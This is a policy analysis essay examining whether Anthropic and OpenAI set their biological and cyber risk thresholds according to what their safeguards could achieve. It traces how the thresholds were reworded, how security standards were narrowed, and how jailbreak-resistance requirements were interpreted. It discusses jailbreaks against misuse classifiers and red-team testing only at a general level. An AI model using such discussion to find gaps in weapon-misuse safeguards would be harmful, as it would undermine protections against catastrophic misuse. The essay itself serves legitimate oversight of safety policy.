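A change between Anthropic's first two policies offers some support for the idea that the company chose the novice threshold because safeguards can meet it. The 2023 policy's misuse trigger covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophe by spreading capabilities to more people, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. The 2024 weapons threshold left out new methods of attack, which are more a concern about experts. Anthropic's summary of the 2024 changes doesn't mention this narrowing. The company may have dropped the harder part of the problem, or it may have decided that a vague trigger was difficult to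 test and that novices were the more urgent concern.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, it wrote that they specify what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improve. On this account, a threshold marks the point where existing safeguards stop being good enough, so those safeguards do help determine where it goes. Refusal training was inadequate against anyone who could copy a jailbreak, so the ability to seriously help novices was a natural first threshold.

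Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later described the company's original policy in similar terms, as a set of "if-then" commitments. Under these commitments, the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability.

Other developers' frameworks also make the first version less likely as a general explanation. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had one biological level for amateurs and another for experts, and the company had not yet matched specific safeguards to either. Meta's 2025 framework included scenarios for both low-skill and high-skill actors. Both companies considered experts from the beginning, without waiting for safeguards that could stop them.

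### Fitting the safeguards to the threshold

There is better evidence that Anthropic chose safeguards to suit a threshold it had set for other reasons. The security standard in Version 2.2 of its policy doesn't cover theft by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's reason is that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". If a model can help only novices, Anthropic doesn't need to keep it from a state that has its own weapons scientists.

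Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) pairs a threshold and a safeguard in much the same way. In his example, if a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that ordinary consumers have no easy way to get that help. He doesn't ask the developer to stop a team of skilled attackers. A safeguard against ordinary consumers is easier to build, but it also follows from the threat, because a novice would probably look for an easy way.

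Matching safeguards to a threat can still become an excuse to require less of them. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who could get access to the systems that handle a model's weights, even if no state had recruited them.

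Anthropic argued that the novice threat involves large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so employees add little to the risk. That argument is reasonable for an employee who wants to make a weapon, but weaker for one who wants to publish the weights, because a single leak could give an unguarded model to every novice with the means to run it. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it had to show compliance.

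Some developers may be unable to provide safeguards that meet the novice threshold. Version 2.2 acknowledges that the required tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass for a developer that releases a model's weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards. To set a standard that any developer could meet at the novice threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a different one for open-weight models.

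The policy also covered what Anthropic would do if it reached the threshold before its safeguards were ready. The company could temporarily block certain answers or switch users to a weaker model. If that wasn't enough, it would withdraw the model from service, and if it couldn't secure the weights, it would delete them. Anthropic thought it would rarely need such drastic steps, but it would have had little reason to plan for them if it had been confident that its safeguards were already adequate.

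### How Anthropic read its own standard

Version 2.2 required safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. That could mean many things. According to the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic took it to mean that the company had to identify the most likely ways AI could help people obtain these weapons, mainly through public universal jailbreaks, and put "significant obstacles" in their way.

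Anthropic openly discusses stricter readings. Someone could argue that it must guard against every path to harm, including unlikely ones, or that its safeguards must be 100% effective. Anthropic rejects both for three reasons:

- The policy doesn't say that the standard is so strict.
- The policy requires Anthropic to monitor for jailbreaks and fix them quickly, which assumes that some attacks will succeed.
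- Very strict measures could cost far more than they are worth and take effort away from other ways of reducing risk.

The report also says that some of the unlikely paths would be "far harder to guard against". By Anthropic's own account, then, difficulty and cost influenced how it read its requirement. This is much stronger evidence of their influence than anything Anthropic says about the choice of threshold.

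However, the two alternatives the report rejects are extreme. Hardly any security system is 100% effective, and few people would insist that one must be. Anthropic could have considered a standard in between, such as requiring that even a skilled attacker with two months to spend would usually fail. It could also have required strong evidence on the second most likely route as well as the most likely one. The report doesn't explain why such standards would have been too demanding.

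The requirement seems to have become less demanding over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test in which world-class experts, working with prompt engineers (specialists in getting results from AI models), failed to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Version 2.2 required tests showing that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. The 2025 report interpreted the overall standard as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely paths.

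Anthropic's classifiers might well have failed the 2023 test. Testers had found several jailbreaks by May 2025, and it would have been a matter of judgement whether the mostly degraded answers amounted to significant help. The 2025 interpretation allowed a small number of jailbreaks as long as they were hard to find and Anthropic could fix them.

Version 2.2 left room for such judgements. A footnote says the policy doesn't specify how many hours testers should spend, how much access they should have or what counts as a pass. Anthropic argued that these depend on other factors, such as how quickly it can respond to a jailbreak. That makes technical sense, because a jailbreak that lasts a day is less dangerous than one that lasts a year. But leaving the details open also let Anthropic settle them late, and it explained them in the same report in which it declared the standard met.

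There was a reason for the interpretation, though it may also have been convenient. A public jailbreak can help every novice who finds it, while a private one helps only a few people, so a company that cared only about reducing risk from novices might also have started with public jailbreaks.

By February 2026, Anthropic had tied its promise on novices to safeguards it already had. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company will "maintain or improve on" those protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. So the first version of the claim is wrong about how Anthropic chose the threshold in 2024, but it fairly describes what the company now promises at that threshold.

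### OpenAI's Critical level

A developer that set thresholds only where it had safeguards wouldn't have created OpenAI's expert threshold, which OpenAI calls Critical. The 2025 framework doesn't list any safeguards for a model that reaches Critical in biology. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. AI Lab Watch criticised this gap, saying OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

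The gap is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI chose its thresholds because safeguards could meet them. Critical is also the stricter commitment on paper. At High, OpenAI can continue development if it has suitable security, but it must have safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it must stop development until it has decided what safeguards it needs.

But OpenAI controls how long such a halt lasts, because it writes the missing standard itself. It could end the halt within a week by writing a weak one. The framework also requires safeguards at Critical to sufficiently minimise the risk even during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

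In cybersecurity, a model has already approached a threshold for which the framework hasn't specified safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

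OpenAI did stop some work in between. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended many projects related to Astra or hacking until they could meet a tougher security standard. This was a substantial response, though some development continued.

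The episode shows that a threshold can have an effect before anyone has designed the safeguards for it, but also that waiting to design them has a drawback. OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical 25 days after first suspecting it, and had to decide on protections while a valuable new model was nearly ready. It would face the same pressure if a model reached Critical in biology. A mistake there could be harder to put right, because a software company can often fix a security flaw after an attack, but nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread.

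OpenAI has a chance to specify the biological safeguards in advance, in the new framework that it announced in August.

### Why Anthropic reworded its expert threshold

Anthropic's expert threshold has changed more often than its novice threshold. In February 2026, the expert test was whether a model could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert members, to obtain weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. On 26 May, Anthropic adopted the current test, which is whether a model could "functionally substitute" for the world-leading specialist a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

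The new wording requires the model to do more, because a tool can significantly help a team without replacing its most important missing member. But Anthropic also lowered the required damage to a level "comparable to or worse than" that of COVID-19. The table shows how the two definitions would apply to four imaginary models.

| What the model gives an expert-backed team | February 2026 definition | May 2026 definition |
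|---|---|---|
| Significant help with a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Significant help with a new weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Reached | Not reached |
| A substitute for a leading specialist on a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 | Not reached | Reached |
| A substitute for a leading specialist on a new weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Reached | Reached |

Anthropic says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.8 calls the change a clarification rather than a substantive revision. That description is hard to accept, because a model in the second row would have reached the old threshold but doesn't reach the new one.

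A critic could argue that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it. In June 2026, the month after the change, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and concluded that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Under the February wording, that conclusion would have raised the question of whether the model had reached the expert threshold. Anthropic could still have argued that it hadn't, if it thought the likely damage fell short of "far beyond" COVID-19. Under the May wording, it can also argue that significant help isn't enough.

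Anthropic may also have had a more innocent reason for the change, which is that "significantly help" is too vague. Almost any good research assistant might qualify, since experts can save time with a model that only summarises papers. Under the new wording, the test is whether the model removes a specific barrier, the shortage of top specialists. Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research more than once, and admits that this one "has proven difficult to operationalize". The repeated changes may show that the company struggles to define these abilities, whether or not the changes suit it.

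Anthropic's behaviour also doesn't fit very well with the suspicion that it reworded the threshold to avoid adding safeguards. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic promises in its policy to extend protections at the expert threshold only to "the most likely vectors" for novel weapons, and Fable 5's filter initially covered much more than that. The rewording may have let Anthropic avoid announcing that it had crossed a threshold, but the company still restricted the model.

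The new definition still has weaknesses. It assumes that the main barrier to novel weapons is access to scarce expertise. If laboratory practice or repeated failure matters more, a model could greatly increase the danger without replacing any specialist. For example, a team with a 50% chance of completing each of a project's five stages has about a 3% chance of completing them all. A model that raises the chance at each stage to 80% raises the overall chance to about 33%. The team might still need a leading specialist to succeed reliably, and the definition doesn't say how reliable the model must be to count as a substitute.

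### Would choosing a threshold for feasibility be a fault?

A company is more useful when it makes only promises it can keep than when it makes grand promises and drops them. Version 3.4 lists goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable" and says that such goals have pushed Anthropic to do difficult work in the past. The novice threshold is a good example, since Anthropic put classifiers into service seven months after publishing its October 2024 plan. If it had promised to stop every expert by the same date, its staff might have decided the task was hopeless and put less effort into stopping novices.

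Anthropic also argues that one company can't keep the whole industry safe. If it paused to build better protections while others released models without them, the least careful developers would determine how fast the industry moved, and Anthropic would lose influence. For this reason, it separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. The argument is strongest if a competitor has an equally capable model, because a hostile expert could switch to it. It is weaker if Anthropic's model is ahead, because releasing it would give the expert capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

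The separation also shows what Anthropic thinks it can achieve. For novices, it expects to "continuously meet" the standard it recommends for the industry, though it can't guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for experts. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more topics, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise governments on detecting and responding to them. Its industry recommendation for experts goes further, with safeguards that even well-resourced attackers couldn't reliably jailbreak and security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. That level is meant to protect against highly capable state hackers.

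So Anthropic still has a threshold for the graver threat, but it promises to do less in response than it says safety would require. The policy includes two promises to delay development if necessary, one that applies if Anthropic has a clear lead and another that applies if its competitors all have strong protections. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that reached only the expert weapons threshold wouldn't trigger either promise, although the company says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

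The best argument against setting thresholds only where safeguards can meet them is that a danger exists whether or not anyone can prevent it. A town that issued flood warnings only when its barriers could hold the water would give no warning of the worst floods, when people most needed to leave. An expert threshold is useful even without safeguards, because it can require a developer to withhold a model or delay building it. A policy that sets thresholds only where the company has safeguards will never require either.

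Feasibility can therefore reasonably influence which safeguards a developer builds and how it phases them in, but it shouldn't influence what the developer counts as dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework separates these questions better than Anthropic's current policy, because in it OpenAI defines a danger, acknowledges having no safeguards for it, and promises to halt development until it has specified some. That promise will be much harder to keep than a promise to maintain existing classifiers. OpenAI's partial pause over Astra suggests that the company would take the promise seriously, but also that it might not halt all development.
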